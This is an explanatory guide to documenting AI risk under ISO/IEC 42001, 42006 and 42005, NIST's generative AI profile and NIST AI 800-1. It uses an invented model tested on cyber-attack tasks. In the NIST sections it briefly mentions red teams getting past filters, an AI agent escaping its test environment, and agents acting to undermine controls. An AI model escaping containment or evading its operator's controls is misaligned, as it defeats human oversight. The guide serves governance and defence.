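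Before the certifier grants a certificate, the client must correct any major nonconformity and the certifier must verify the correction. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. If the certifier can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. People who didn't carry out the audit make the final decision on certification.

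A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier audits representative parts of the management system in the first and second years, starting within 12 months of the certification decision. It then does a full recertification audit in the third year, before the certificate expires. A developer may release several models between audits, so an auditor may first examine a release decision months after customers started using the model.

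The certificate must state its scope (the activities, products and services it covers) and identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. Readers still need to check the wording, because a scope such as "Operation of the customer API" would leave unclear whether the auditors looked at training, and could exclude a model that only the developer's own staff use.

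ISO/IEC 42006 also contains rules meant to keep certifiers independent. They can't advise their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out a client's internal audits. They may point out opportunities for improvement but can't recommend specific solutions. They can't outsource the certification work to another organisation.

Each auditor must have at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection and at least one year of work involving AI. The standard also requires earlier audit experience and 24 hours of relevant training. Until 2027, a team leader can substitute experience of three information security audits for three AI audits. The team as a whole must know all the Annex A controls and the technical area it is auditing, and it can bring in technical experts. One year of AI-related work seems modest preparation for questioning a frontier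 developer's red team, so the audit depends heavily on which experts the certifier brings.

Some developers will be reluctant to show auditors source code, raw data or successful attack prompts. Before the audit, the certifier must ask which records the developer wants to withhold and decide whether it can audit adequately without them. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the developer arranges access. This is a useful safeguard, but outsiders are unlikely to learn which records were withheld, because the certifier must keep most of what it learns confidential.

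Outsiders also struggle to judge the length of an audit, because the rules for calculating it are in an annex to ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) sells for 159 Swiss francs.

### A certificate without published results or a capability threshold

Another developer might rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and let its chief executive accept anything below critical. It might publish no test results and have no capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. It could still earn a valid certificate if it applied its scale consistently, treated risks as planned, kept the required records and corrected its mistakes. It would have to consider foreseeable misuse such as cyber-attacks, but it could rate that risk "high" and still release the model.

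The standard leaves publication almost entirely to the developer. The developer must make its AI policy and list of necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". It "can" share the results of an impact assessment where appropriate, but does not have to. A member of the public might therefore see only the certificate.

The certificate must make clear that it doesn't authorise labelling products, processes or services. Certifiers must also stop clients from implying that the certificate covers a product. A developer that advertised the example model as "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" would be misusing its certificate, because the auditors certified how the company manages AI, not the model.

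The objection to relying on the standard is that it checks process rather than safety. If the developer of the example model had set its limit at 15 tasks, it could have accepted the result of 12 without adding safeguards, and its records could have been just as well kept. ISO/IEC 42001 does require the developer to consider harm to society and have managers accept the residual risk, but those managers can accept a high level of risk.

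The reply is that nobody can judge safety without reliable records. The result of 2 of 40 is useful only if people know which model and safeguards the team tested and whether the model has changed since. Because R-17 identified the tested version, the developer in the example discovered that an update had weakened its protection. Without that record, it could have kept quoting the old result in good faith.

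The reply is convincing, but it supports a narrower claim than buyers may assume. A certificate is some evidence that a developer knows what it tested and who approved the release. Even that is uncertain, because auditors check only samples and must say so in their reports. A certificate is very little evidence that the remaining risk is low, and outsiders can't inspect the records unless the developer shares them.

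Certifying the model itself would require a separate scheme. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) allows an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to form part of a product certification scheme under another standard, ISO/IEC 17065. The scheme's operator would still have to decide how many of the 40 tasks a certified model could solve.

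## Writing an impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and societies, but the standard largely lets it choose the method and the layout of the record. Practice varies, and *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) finds no consensus on what such assessments should contain or how to report them to the public.

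ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment*, published in May 2025, covers the assessment process in clause 5 and the written record in clause 6, and one of its five annexes is a template. It is guidance, and organizations cannot be certified against it, so an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who reads an assessment based on it still judges that assessment against ISO/IEC 42001.

Summaries can make the guidance sound stricter than it is. The law firm CMS writes in its guide, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, that "reassessment is required" after certain changes, but under ISO/IEC's final draft of January 2025, the organisation "should consider" reassessment. The published edition has the same clause headings as that draft, though the wording beneath them may differ. A developer that plans to quote the standard should buy the 39-page published edition, which ISO sells for 181 Swiss francs.

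### When to assess, and who approves the result

ISO recommends assessments throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after release. The draft leaves the exact timing to the organisation, but lists changes that should make it consider a new assessment. These include changes to:

- the intended use, the users or what customers expect
- the data, the type or complexity of the system, or its performance
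- the environment in which the system operates
- laws, contracts, internal policies or the people affected
- the countries and sectors in which the organisation works.

The organisation should do the new assessment before it makes the change. In the earlier example, the developer would then have seen the update's result of 5 of 40 tasks before customers received the new version.

A developer can use a short questionnaire to identify high-risk systems and write full impact assessments only for those, as long as it documents what it means by "high-risk". A developer with a very narrow definition would have few assessments to write, so an outside reader should look at the definition before counting the assessments.

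The developer should also assign responsibility for setting the scope, finding the resources, reporting the results and consulting people who can contribute. The draft's examples include researchers, sales staff, lawyers and labour representatives. Those responsible need relevant experience and access to the necessary information.

The organisation chooses who approves the assessment. CMS explains that the approval procedure should specify who signs off and when the organisation needs outside validation. For the example model, the head of safety could approve routine assessments, and the chief executive could approve those for sensitive uses. A sales director would be a poor choice as sole approver, because a refusal could cost their own department revenue.

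### Sensitive and restricted uses

A sensitive use is one that can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies. A restricted use is one that a law, a contract or the organisation's own policy limits. Ranking job applicants is a sensitive use because a biased ranking could keep people from getting work. It is also restricted if the developer's terms allow it only when a person reviews each decision.

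Clause 5.7 covers the thresholds for putting a use in these categories. According to CMS, the thresholds are based on legal requirements, stakeholder expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art. The developer should also document what happens once a use crosses a threshold, such as a further review or a decision by someone more senior.

These thresholds classify uses, whereas the earlier limit of 4 of 40 tasks is a capability threshold. A developer can also include capability thresholds in its assessment.

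### Filling in the template

The template in Annex E largely follows the headings of clause 6. It starts with the system's description, capabilities, purpose, and intended and unintended uses. The next parts cover data, algorithms and models, then the languages, places and constraints of the deployment environment. The last parts cover the people affected, the benefits and harms, system failures and foreseeable misuse. The annex is "informative", which in ISO standards means optional, so a developer can change the template or use another.

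A short extract for the example model might read as follows. The details are invented.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Writes and analyses text and code. Solves 12 of 40 cyber-attack tasks without safeguards and 2 with them |
| Intended uses | Help with writing, analysis and programming |
| Unintended uses | Breaking into computer systems; rejecting job applicants without human review |
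| Data | Public web pages and licensed text, mostly in English; origin recorded for each dataset |
| Model | Version number, training method and test dates |
| Deployment environment | Customers' own software, in any sector, through the API |
| People affected | Customers, their users, and third parties such as victims of data theft |
| Benefits and harms | Faster repair of faulty software; unfair treatment of people whom customers assess with the model |
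| Failure | Code that looks correct but contains a security flaw |
| Foreseeable misuse | A criminal uses the API to break into a company's network |
| Measures | Request filter, usage logs, 200 hours of red-teaming; 2 of 40 tasks remain |

The last row comes from clause 6.9, on measures to address harms and benefits. The draft template has no separate heading for these measures, so the developer should add one or list each measure beside the harm it addresses.

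Standards Australia's adoption of the standard, *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), lists eight headings for benefits and harms: accountability, transparency, fairness and discrimination, privacy, reliability, safety, explainability and environmental impact. A full assessment would estimate the size and likelihood of each impact and note where objectives conflict. For example, usage logs help the developer catch attackers but reduce customers' privacy.

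The draft defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as unintended use that can result from the readily predictable behaviour of *intended users*. The definition comes from a general ISO/IEC guide on safety, and the draft's notes mention children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Read literally, the definition could let a developer leave out a criminal who opens an account to attack a company, because that person is hardly an intended user. The attack does fall under the wider category of unintended use, which covers any use the system wasn't designed for, so a careful developer would record it there as well.

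### One model with thousands of uses

The entry for intended uses is the weakest in the extract because, although it is accurate, a reviewer could learn very little from it. A company that sells software for reading X-rays can describe its users, the patients and the likely errors, but customers of the example model could use the same API to draft a novel, explain a tax form or rank job applicants. The list of people affected therefore has to include almost everyone, and the developer can't estimate how likely a harm is without knowing how often customers use the model in ways that could cause it.

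Developers have described the same difficulty in interviews. *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) examines how developers document generative models on open-source platforms. One developer interviewed for the paper said he could properly define the use of a model he had worked on earlier, which detected empathy in text, but not the use of a language model. Some developers asked lawyers or other specialists to help set boundaries. Others wrote very little about intended uses and expected whoever used the model to take responsibility for its effects.

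IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) lists an "incomplete usage definition" as a separate risk, because the relevant risks depend on the use. The problem also arises outside ISO. Microsoft's public template, as described in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), starts with intended uses and then covers restricted, sensitive and unsupported ones.

One workaround is to assess each product separately. The developer of the example model might write one assessment for its own chatbot and another for a coding assistant, each with identifiable users and a known setting. This works well for the developer's own products but doesn't cover the products customers build. Customers could assess those themselves, but they know little about the training data or the red team's findings unless the developer shares them. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) points out that many organisations may supply parts of one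 product built on a general-purpose model, so someone has to work out who is responsible for each part. The draft helps a little, since the scope of an assessment can include the organisation's role, such as model provider or product provider.

The developer could instead assess classes of use, such as programming, health advice and decisions about employment. It could manage a dozen classes and spend most of its time on the sensitive ones. But uses within a class can differ greatly in risk. A mistake that is harmless in a student's practice program could injure someone in hospital software. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that broad categories such as bias and hallucination (a model's invention of false information) give little indication of how a failure will appear in a particular application. It also cites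 a 2025 study by Rein in which code that passed automated tests was often still unfit for use. A good average score for programming would therefore be weak evidence about any one customer's software.

The remaining option is to assess the model itself. This suits the cyber-attack result, because every product built on the model may inherit the same ability. It also avoids repeating the same tests in each product's assessment. However, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that a model-level assessment leaves out how people use the model, how a company builds it into a product and how the organisation around it works. No test of the model alone would show whether a recruiter reads the applications it ranks low. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and different prompts can also change test results. A customer that connected the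 example model to tools for running code might get it to solve more than 2 of the 40 tasks.

That paper makes its argument about regulation, but the argument applies equally to voluntary assessments. It is a good reason not to rely on a model-level assessment alone. A model-level assessment is still useful, because developers need to know what the model can do before they can sensibly assess any product.

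A developer could sensibly combine the three by assessing the model once per version, adding an assessment for each sensitive class of use, and writing a separate one for each product it sells. ISO/IEC 42005 allows this because the organisation sets the scope and decides when it can reuse an earlier assessment. Customers would then need enough of the results to assess their own products.

Even this combination misses uses that the developer never hears about. If customers start using the example model to advise people on medication, the intended use hasn't changed, because the developer didn't decide to change it. The draft's list of reasons for reassessment is open-ended, so the developer can add its own, such as a monthly check of usage logs for new sensitive uses.

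### How risk management differs

ISO/IEC 23894:2023 is SC 42's guidance on managing AI risk. It starts from the organisation because it builds on ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. An impact assessment starts from the people the system affects, whether or not harm to them also harms the organisation.

Suppose a customer uses the example model to rank job applicants and it unfairly marks down older people. The impact assessment would record the jobs they might miss out on. The risk assessment would also consider lawsuits, lost customers and damage to the developer's reputation. If the applicants never found out, the risk to the developer might look small while the harm to them stayed the same. The developer should therefore consider the results of the impact assessment in the risk assessment, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

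techUK's *Why consider AI system impact assessments* draws the line elsewhere. The British trade association describes impact assessments as identifying foreseeable impacts and risk assessments as setting strategies to reduce them. That is a useful first approximation, but ISO/IEC 42005 also has a clause on measures, so both documents deal with mitigation.

### Deciding who is told what

The completed assessment will contain more than any one reader should see. ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, which ISO published in November 2025, can help the developer divide it among readers. The standard defines types of information about AI systems and relates them to different stakeholders' goals. arc42's software-quality reference *ISO/IEC 12792* suggests using the taxonomy to decide which information goes to which group.

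Customers of the example model need to know its unintended uses so that they don't build a hiring tool that rejects people automatically. Job applicants need to know that a model helped rank them, but only the customer can tell them.

A common vocabulary makes gaps easier to notice, such as a missing entry for limitations in a customer guide. It doesn't determine whether the public should see the result of the test run without safeguards.

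### What SC 42 is preparing for general-purpose models

ISO's list of SC 42 projects, as it stood on 22 June 2026, has no title that mentions general-purpose, foundation or frontier models. The closest projects are:

- TS 25568, guidance on risks in generative AI systems, at the committee draft stage
- amendments that add generative AI to SC 42's standards on terminology and machine learning
- ISO/IEC 25623, a framework for describing machine learning models
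- TS 42119-7, on red-teaming
- TS 42119-8, on assessing the quality of systems that generate text from prompts.

The last three were still in early drafting. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* reports that Singapore's government agency for the digital economy calls 42119-8 the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. ISO's *New work items* (2026) for August lists AI projects for tourism and space systems from other committees but apparently none from SC 42. NIST's documentation template could also reach SC 42 as a proposal.

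One proposal does cover general-purpose language models by name. *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models*, a project page from Serbia's standards body (ISS), describes planned rules on testing, bias and risk management. Voting closed in December 2025, and by late January ISS listed the project as a preliminary work item, a stage before formal development. The proposal covers open models and excludes proprietary ones, so it won't apply to the example model even if SC 42 takes it up unchanged.

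## Recording risk decisions under NIST's generative AI profile

An impact assessment describes whom a model could harm and how. The developer also needs to record what it did about each risk, what evidence it relied on, and who accepted any remaining risk. NIST covers these decisions in two free documents, a general framework and a supplement for generative AI.

### Four functions and 212 suggested actions

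NIST (2023) wrote the AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use by organisations that develop or use AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions. NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894 Information technology* (2023) defines "govern" as building a culture of risk management, "map" as understanding the context and identifying the risks in it, and "measure" as assessing, analysing or tracking those risks. The fourth function, "manage", covers the response to them.

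For the example model, deciding who may approve a release is part of the Govern function. Recognizing that criminals might use the API is part of Map, running the 40 cyber-attack tasks is part of Measure, and filtering requests is part of Manage.

Each function in the framework has numbered subcategories that describe a result. For Measure 2.7, for instance, the result is that the organisation has evaluated and documented the system's security. The supplement, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024), lists suggested actions under these subcategories, so MS-2.7-007 is the seventh action under Measure 2.7. It contains 212 actions, 47 of which call for documentation or disclosure.

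| Function | Subcategories covered | Suggested actions | Actions calling for documentation or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 15 | 58 | 13 |
| Map | 9 | 39 | 9 |
| Measure | 16 | 72 | 16 |
| Manage | 9 | 43 | 9 |
| Total | 49 | 212 | 47 |

The last column includes actions that explicitly call for documenting, recording, reporting, disclosing, publishing or sharing something, or for having a process to do so. Communicating an incident counts as reporting it. The column excludes actions that call only for a test or a contract clause, even though both would normally leave a written record.

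Counting only the 47 actions understates the paperwork, because 25 of the 49 subcategory headings also mention documentation. For example, the red-teaming action MS-2.7-007 doesn't mention a record, but a developer would still need one to achieve the result in the heading above it. Developers have to make very little of this material public. Only one action, MG-4.2-001, uses the word "publish", and it covers reports on a system's performance, the feedback received and the improvements made.

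### The twelve risks

NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses. The profile names twelve:

- CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation: false content that a model presents confidently
- dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement of self-harm
- data privacy: leaks or unauthorised use of personal data
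- environmental impacts, such as the energy used in training
- harmful bias or homogenization: discrimination, uneven performance between groups, or outputs that are too alike
- human-AI configuration: people relying on a system too much, or avoiding it without good reason
- information integrity: large-scale misinformation and disinformation
- information security: help with cyber-attacks, and attacks on the AI system itself
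- intellectual property: copying of protected works or exposure of trade secrets
- obscene, degrading or abusive content, including sexual images of children
- value chain and component integration: data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has checked properly.

### Actions that produce the main records

NIST suggests setting minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria and reviewing them in the "go/no-go" procedure for deployment (GV-1.3-002). It sets no numerical values, so the example developer's limit of 4 of 40 tasks would qualify, as would a much looser one. NIST also calls for a plan to halt development or deployment if a system poses an unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007). The plan should identify who can order a halt, since one is unlikely to happen if it needs the approval of everyone who wants the release.

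Several actions deal with tests and their limits. Under MS-2.8-002, the developer documents the instructions it gave its red team. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the team spent its 200 hours on cyber-attacks or on every kind of harm. MS-2.13-001 calls for evidence that a metric measures what the developer intends, and for documentation of any bias or statistical variance in it. For the example model, the developer would have to explain why solving 40 prepared tasks indicates an ability to break into real networks. Under MS-1.1-009, the developer also records which risks it can't measure quantitatively and why.

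Action GV-1.2-001 suggests policies for documenting the origin and history of training data and generated data. It also calls for balancing this documentation against the proprietary nature of training methods, which leaves developers room to keep details confidential.

For components from other companies, GV-6.2-001 suggests documenting supply chain risks to find out where the developer depends too heavily on outside data and what it could use instead. MG-3.1-003 suggests a new assessment after fine-tuning, after someone connects a model to documents it can consult, and when a company puts another company's model to a use that the first tests didn't cover. Under that action, a customer that turned the example model into a medical assistant would do its own assessment.

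MG-1.3-001 is the most useful action for recording a release decision. Under it, the developer should record the trade-offs, the decision process, and the relevant measurements and feedback for risks within its tolerance. The developer should mitigate, transfer or avoid any risk above that tolerance. Under MS-4.2-005, the developer should also record how the results of red-teaming and similar exercises influenced design, deployment and monitoring. If the red team got past a filter and the developer released the model anyway, this record should explain why.

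GV-4.3-002 lists the fields for recording an incident: a system identifier, title, reporter, source, data reported, date, description, impacts and the people affected. MG-4.3-002 calls for procedures to record errors, near-misses and negative impacts, so it covers failures that didn't hurt anyone.

### Testing before release, and disclosing incidents

Appendix A explains the four considerations, drawn from a public working group, that the actions mainly address. NIST suggests extending existing governance controls, such as change management and whistleblower protection, to generative AI. The guidance on content provenance describes watermarks, metadata and other ways to trace where data and generated content came from. The advice on the other two considerations, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, is more useful for safety documentation.

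NIST warns that current pre-deployment tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or badly matched to how people will use a system. Passing a professional licensing exam doesn't show that a model can do the job reliably. Attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules may not measure its reliability systematically either. Laboratory results can also differ from results in use, partly because small changes in a prompt can change the output. These warnings are a good reason to record the test conditions with every score.

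The appendix describes three ways developers can get structured feedback from people: consulting users and affected communities, running field tests that simulate real use, and using red teams. A red team may consist of specialists, members of the public, both, or people working with AI. NIST links the quality of the results to the team's background and expertise, so the record for the example model should include both. If all six members were chemists, their 200 hours of work would provide little evidence about cyber-attacks. NIST also advises analyzing the findings further before using them in a decision.

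For incident disclosure, the appendix uses the OECD's definition of an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system contributes to harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or violates legal rights. An AI agent that escaped its test environment without harming anyone might not qualify, so the developer should log such events as near-misses under MG-4.3-002.

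NIST wrote in 2024 that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents, and that the people running public databases decided case by case what to track. The first point is now out of date, since California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also plans to examine how organisations should log events and share evidence.

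### One record for NIST and ISO

Entry R-17 in the example developer's risk register covers criminals using the API to break into company networks, and falls under information security. It needs more detail about the tests and the decision to serve as a record under the profile. NIST's crosswalk, which matches subcategories of its framework with clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, shows where the same entry helps with the ISO standard.

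| Part of the record | Entry for the example model | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001, from the crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People responsible | Red-team lead for the tests, head of safety for the decision | Govern 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Threshold | At most 4 of 40 tasks with safeguards, set before testing | GV-1.3-002 | 6.1.2 |
| Tests | 12 of 40 without safeguards and 2 with them; six people for 200 hours; logs and model version attached | MS-2.6-007 | 8.2, B.6.2.4 |
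| Instructions | The written brief: get past the filter and obtain help with an attack | MS-2.8-002 | 6.1.2 |
| Limits of the tests | Few tasks, none on a real company's network | MS-2.13-001 | B.6.2.4 |
| Not measured | How many criminals would try, and how much help they would get | MS-1.1-009 | 6.1.2 |
| Residual risk | The 2 tasks the model still solves, with what an attacker would gain | Manage 1.4 | B.5.3, B.6.2.7 |
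| Decision | Release through the API, with request logs; rejected alternative: a trial with 50 customers first | MG-1.3-001 | 6.1.3 |

The model passed, with 2 successes in 40 tasks against the developer's limit of 4, or 10%. But if the tasks were a random sample of the attacks that matter, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 17%, so the true rate could be well above the limit.

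Suppose the head of safety sees this interval and still approves the release, because repeated attempts should show up in the logs and the developer can close an attacker's account. The approval is conditional on testers adding 60 tasks before the next version. R-17 should include the interval, the reasons and the condition. A later reader who disagrees with the decision would then know what it was based on.

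NIST labels each subcategory with broad tasks, such as "AI Deployment" or "Governance and Oversight", but doesn't specify who should sign a risk decision. The developer has to assign named people to these tasks.

Manage 1.4, on documenting residual risk, appears in the table without an action number because the profile skips it. NIST lists actions for only some subcategories, and expects organisations to apply the rest of the framework as well. The NIST crosswalk gives the wording of several others that the profile skips:

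- Map 1.5: determining and documenting risk tolerances
- Measure 2.1: documenting test sets, metrics and tools
- Manage 1.1: deciding whether development or deployment should proceed.

These are central to any release decision, so a developer that worked through the profile alone could miss some of the most important records.

The crosswalk matches the framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and some of its labels are wrong. For example, it titles B.2.2 "Customers" in one place and "AI policy" in others. Many entries point to Annex B, which contains implementation advice. The corresponding requirements are the controls with the same numbers in Annex A, so an auditor checking the tests in R-17 would start from A.6.2.4.

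A match means that both documents cover a subject, but a record that satisfies one may not satisfy the other. R-17 would still have to meet ISO's rules on version control and approval, and the profile has no equivalent set of requirements. A developer that already keeps controlled records for ISO can add the NIST action numbers with little work, while one that starts from the profile has more left to do.

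NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* is a similar table for impact assessments. It matches the framework's accountability category (Govern 2) with the ISO clauses on allocating responsibilities and on approval. The developer could therefore name the same approver in R-17 and in the impact assessment.

### "Speculative risks" of future systems

The profile covers risks for which evidence existed when NIST wrote it. NIST expressly leaves out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced future systems. It explains that some risks are unknown and therefore hard to define or evaluate, and that the science of measuring AI safety is immature. Future versions may cover more risks.

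This was a reasonable way to keep a 2024 document focused on what organisations could test, but NIST didn't apply the rule very strictly. The profile includes CBRN weapons, although it describes that danger partly as a future one and cites studies in which language models gave little more help than a search engine. A developer shouldn't copy that finding into its own records, because the studies tested the models of the time.

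The larger difficulty is that a developer has to decide about a new model before having much evidence about it. Waiting for that evidence could mean waiting for an accident. None of the profile's twelve risks covers a model that works around its operator's controls, though MS-2.7-001 mentions autonomous agents in a list of security threats. By October 2026, this subject was no longer too speculative for official guidance. That month, NIST and two other US agencies issued ten practices concerning agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine controls, ExecutiveGov reported. The practices include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government.

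A developer that records only NIST's twelve risks could have a file that looks complete but has no entry on whether its agents obey their limits. Nothing in the profile prevents the developer from adding this as a thirteenth risk, and MS-3.2-001 suggests a process for identifying emerging risks with the help of outsiders.

### No fixed format or minimum

The profile doesn't fix a format for the records or set a minimum number of actions. Even the incident fields listed in GV-4.3-002 are examples, and each organisation identifies the minimum fields it needs. NIST explains that the right actions depend on the type of risk, the system, its lifecycle stage and the organisation's role. A company that only uses a chatbot can't document how somebody else trained it, and a small firm may have to concentrate on its worst risks.

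In February 2026, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to Commerce Department officials to defend the voluntary, non-prescriptive approach of NIST's AI risk management framework. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) quotes their argument that it gives companies a common language and can work in different jurisdictions.

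However, developers can use a common language and still produce records that aren't comparable. One developer could answer GV-1.3-002 with a numerical threshold and the test logs behind it, and another with a sentence that executives review performance. Both could claim to have followed the profile, and a reader would have no agreed standard for rejecting the second claim. Without such a standard, it is also hard to know what substantial compliance means in the Texas defence.

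Banks and insurers now have more detailed guidance, though it is still voluntary. A partnership led by the US Treasury expanded NIST's framework into 230 controls for financial companies, according to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. The reference guide for these controls gives examples of "effective evidence" that a company has implemented each one. NIST could give similar examples for foundation models without making any action compulsory. For GV-1.3-002, they might include a dated threshold, the test logs and the minutes of the release meeting. AI 800-1 is more specific than the profile about records of misuse risk, but it doesn't cover the profile's other subjects.

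### The planned revision

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for changes to the framework, but its list of references to remove didn't mention the profile. In their letter, the associations described the planned changes as "targeted modifications" and asked officials to keep the framework's core structure. In August 2026, NIST still had a notice on the framework's web page that a revision was in progress. No revised version was publicly known by December.

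The revision could affect the profile anyway, because every action number is based on a subcategory of the framework. For example, MP-1.2-001, on building interdisciplinary teams, belongs to Map 1.2, which NIST might delete or reword because it refers to demographic diversity. One of the profile's risks, information integrity, also covers misinformation, and dozens of actions carry its tag. NIST would have to decide whether to rewrite the affected actions or leave the two documents inconsistent.

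A developer with evidence that its model gives biased hiring advice or invents medical facts should keep recording it even if NIST rewords its framework or deletes the reference to that risk, because the model would still have the risk. The safest approach is to write out each action beside its number and note the version, "NIST AI 600-1, July 2024", so that a record such as R-17 would still make sense if NIST changed the numbering.

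## Documenting misuse risk under NIST AI 800-1

NIST gives more specific advice on misuse in AI 800-1. The second public draft, from January 2025, is mainly for organisations that train "dual-use foundation models". These models have at least tens of billions of parameters, work in many contexts, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. A model meets this definition even if safeguards keep users away from its dangerous abilities. The developer of the example model should therefore decide whether the draft applies based on the 12 cyber-attack tasks the model solves without safeguards, not the 2 it solves with them. The draft does not cover accidents or smaller specialised models.

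### Objectives, practices, recommendations and documentation

NIST sets seven objectives, each with practices that can help achieve it. Each practice has recommendations on how to do it well and documentation items, which are examples of information that could show whether and how the developer carried it out. For example, one practice under the objective of measuring misuse risk is to red-team the safeguards. One recommendation is to give the red team a clearly defined task, and the matching documentation includes the goal the team received.

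| Objective | Practices | Recommendations | Documentation items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | 3 | 19 | 7 |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | 2 | 17 | 5 |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | 5 | 18 | 9 |
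| 7. Disclose how the organisation manages misuse risk | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 94 | 36 |

The draft is voluntary, so a developer can achieve an objective in another way. In that case, NIST suggests keeping a similar level of documentation and explaining why the alternative works at least as well.

The number of items on a topic is a poor guide to its importance. Objective 6 has the most items, largely because it includes several policies on reports from outsiders, while red-teaming has only two.

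### Records to make before training

The developer first documents how it forecasts a planned model's capabilities from proxy models, which are deployed models whose capabilities are probably similar. It records which proxies it chose, which of their capabilities matter for misuse, and how it expects the new model to differ. NIST prefers proxies that many people have used and studied, because they provide evidence of actual misuse. If the forecast is uncertain and the model might need stronger safeguards, the developer should consider testing more often during development.

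The developer then writes threat profiles, each describing a malicious task, who might attempt it, how they could use the model, and how this would cause harm. The developer should break the attack into a chain of tasks and consider how much the model helps with each one. Several profiles can involve the same capability. For example, criminals and a government's hackers might both want a model that finds software flaws, but they have different aims and resources.

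Besides the list of threat profiles, the developer documents how it chose them, why it thinks they cover enough threats, and how it will update them. The coverage explanation deserves some effort because readers can't easily tell from a list which threats are missing.

Each profile also needs a risk assessment, which estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It covers marginal risk, the risk the model adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing tools. In NIST's cyber-attack example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long as before, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, the marginal risk is 25% of the harm that such attacks already cause.

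NIST warns that the relationship is unlikely to be so simple. The effect could be smaller if the extra targets are harder to break into, or larger if cheaper attacks attract more criminals. For rare but very damaging attacks, NIST suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood. The developer should also compare its past predictions about proxy models with what happened, where it can get the information.

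The planning records connect capabilities to safeguards. They include the procedure and criteria for choosing safeguards, the argument that those safeguards are adequate, and the steps to take if later tests suggest they are not. The example developer's limit of 4 of 40 tasks would be one of the criteria, and delaying the release if the model exceeds that limit would be one of the steps.

### Records of security and tests

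NIST distinguishes unauthorised access, such as copying a model's weights, from unauthorised use, such as a customer tricking the model into helping with a crime. Under Objective 3, which concerns access, the developer documents its evidence about the risk of a break-in, including any penetration tests, and summarises its security measures. NIST also recommends waiting until the risk of unauthorised access is low enough before developing a model that depends on confidentiality.

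For capability tests, the developer records the tasks it used for each threat profile, the results and a representative sample of the data. It also describes each method "in enough detail to reproduce it", including the prompts, the model's settings and any other models that graded the answers.

A score of 2 of 40 is hard to interpret without details such as the number of attempts per task. A model that solves a task once in ten tries on average will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Criminals can often keep trying too, for example against a website that nobody monitors closely.

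The remaining record for capability tests is an analysis of how the test tasks relate to the threat. NIST describes five possible relationships, ranging from tasks that closely match the misuse to tasks that are easier. Many cyber tests use puzzles from "capture the flag" competitions, in which players break into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. These puzzles require skills similar to a real attacker's, but they are designed to be small, solvable and entertaining. NIST considers them useful for comparing a model with other models or with people, but not for directly estimating its success against real systems. Failure can be more informative than success, because a model that can't complete one necessary step of an attack is unlikely to manage the whole attack.

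For each red-team exercise, the developer describes:

- the risks that the exercise addresses
- the goal it gave the team
- the team's composition and expertise
- the team's resources, access to the model and time.

It also summarises the results, including the team's own interpretation, which makes it harder for a developer to present a near success as a failure. Under the recommendations, the developer should compare the team with a relevant attacker and make up for any gap, for instance by giving the team more access or dividing a difficult task into smaller ones.

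### Records of deployment and monitoring

Before release, the developer lists its safeguards and summarises the evidence that they work. For each planned deployment, it records the level of access users will get and the misuse risk it expects. It then documents why it decided that the risk was adequately managed and within its own tolerance. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning how to get around safeguards after release. The margin should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain.

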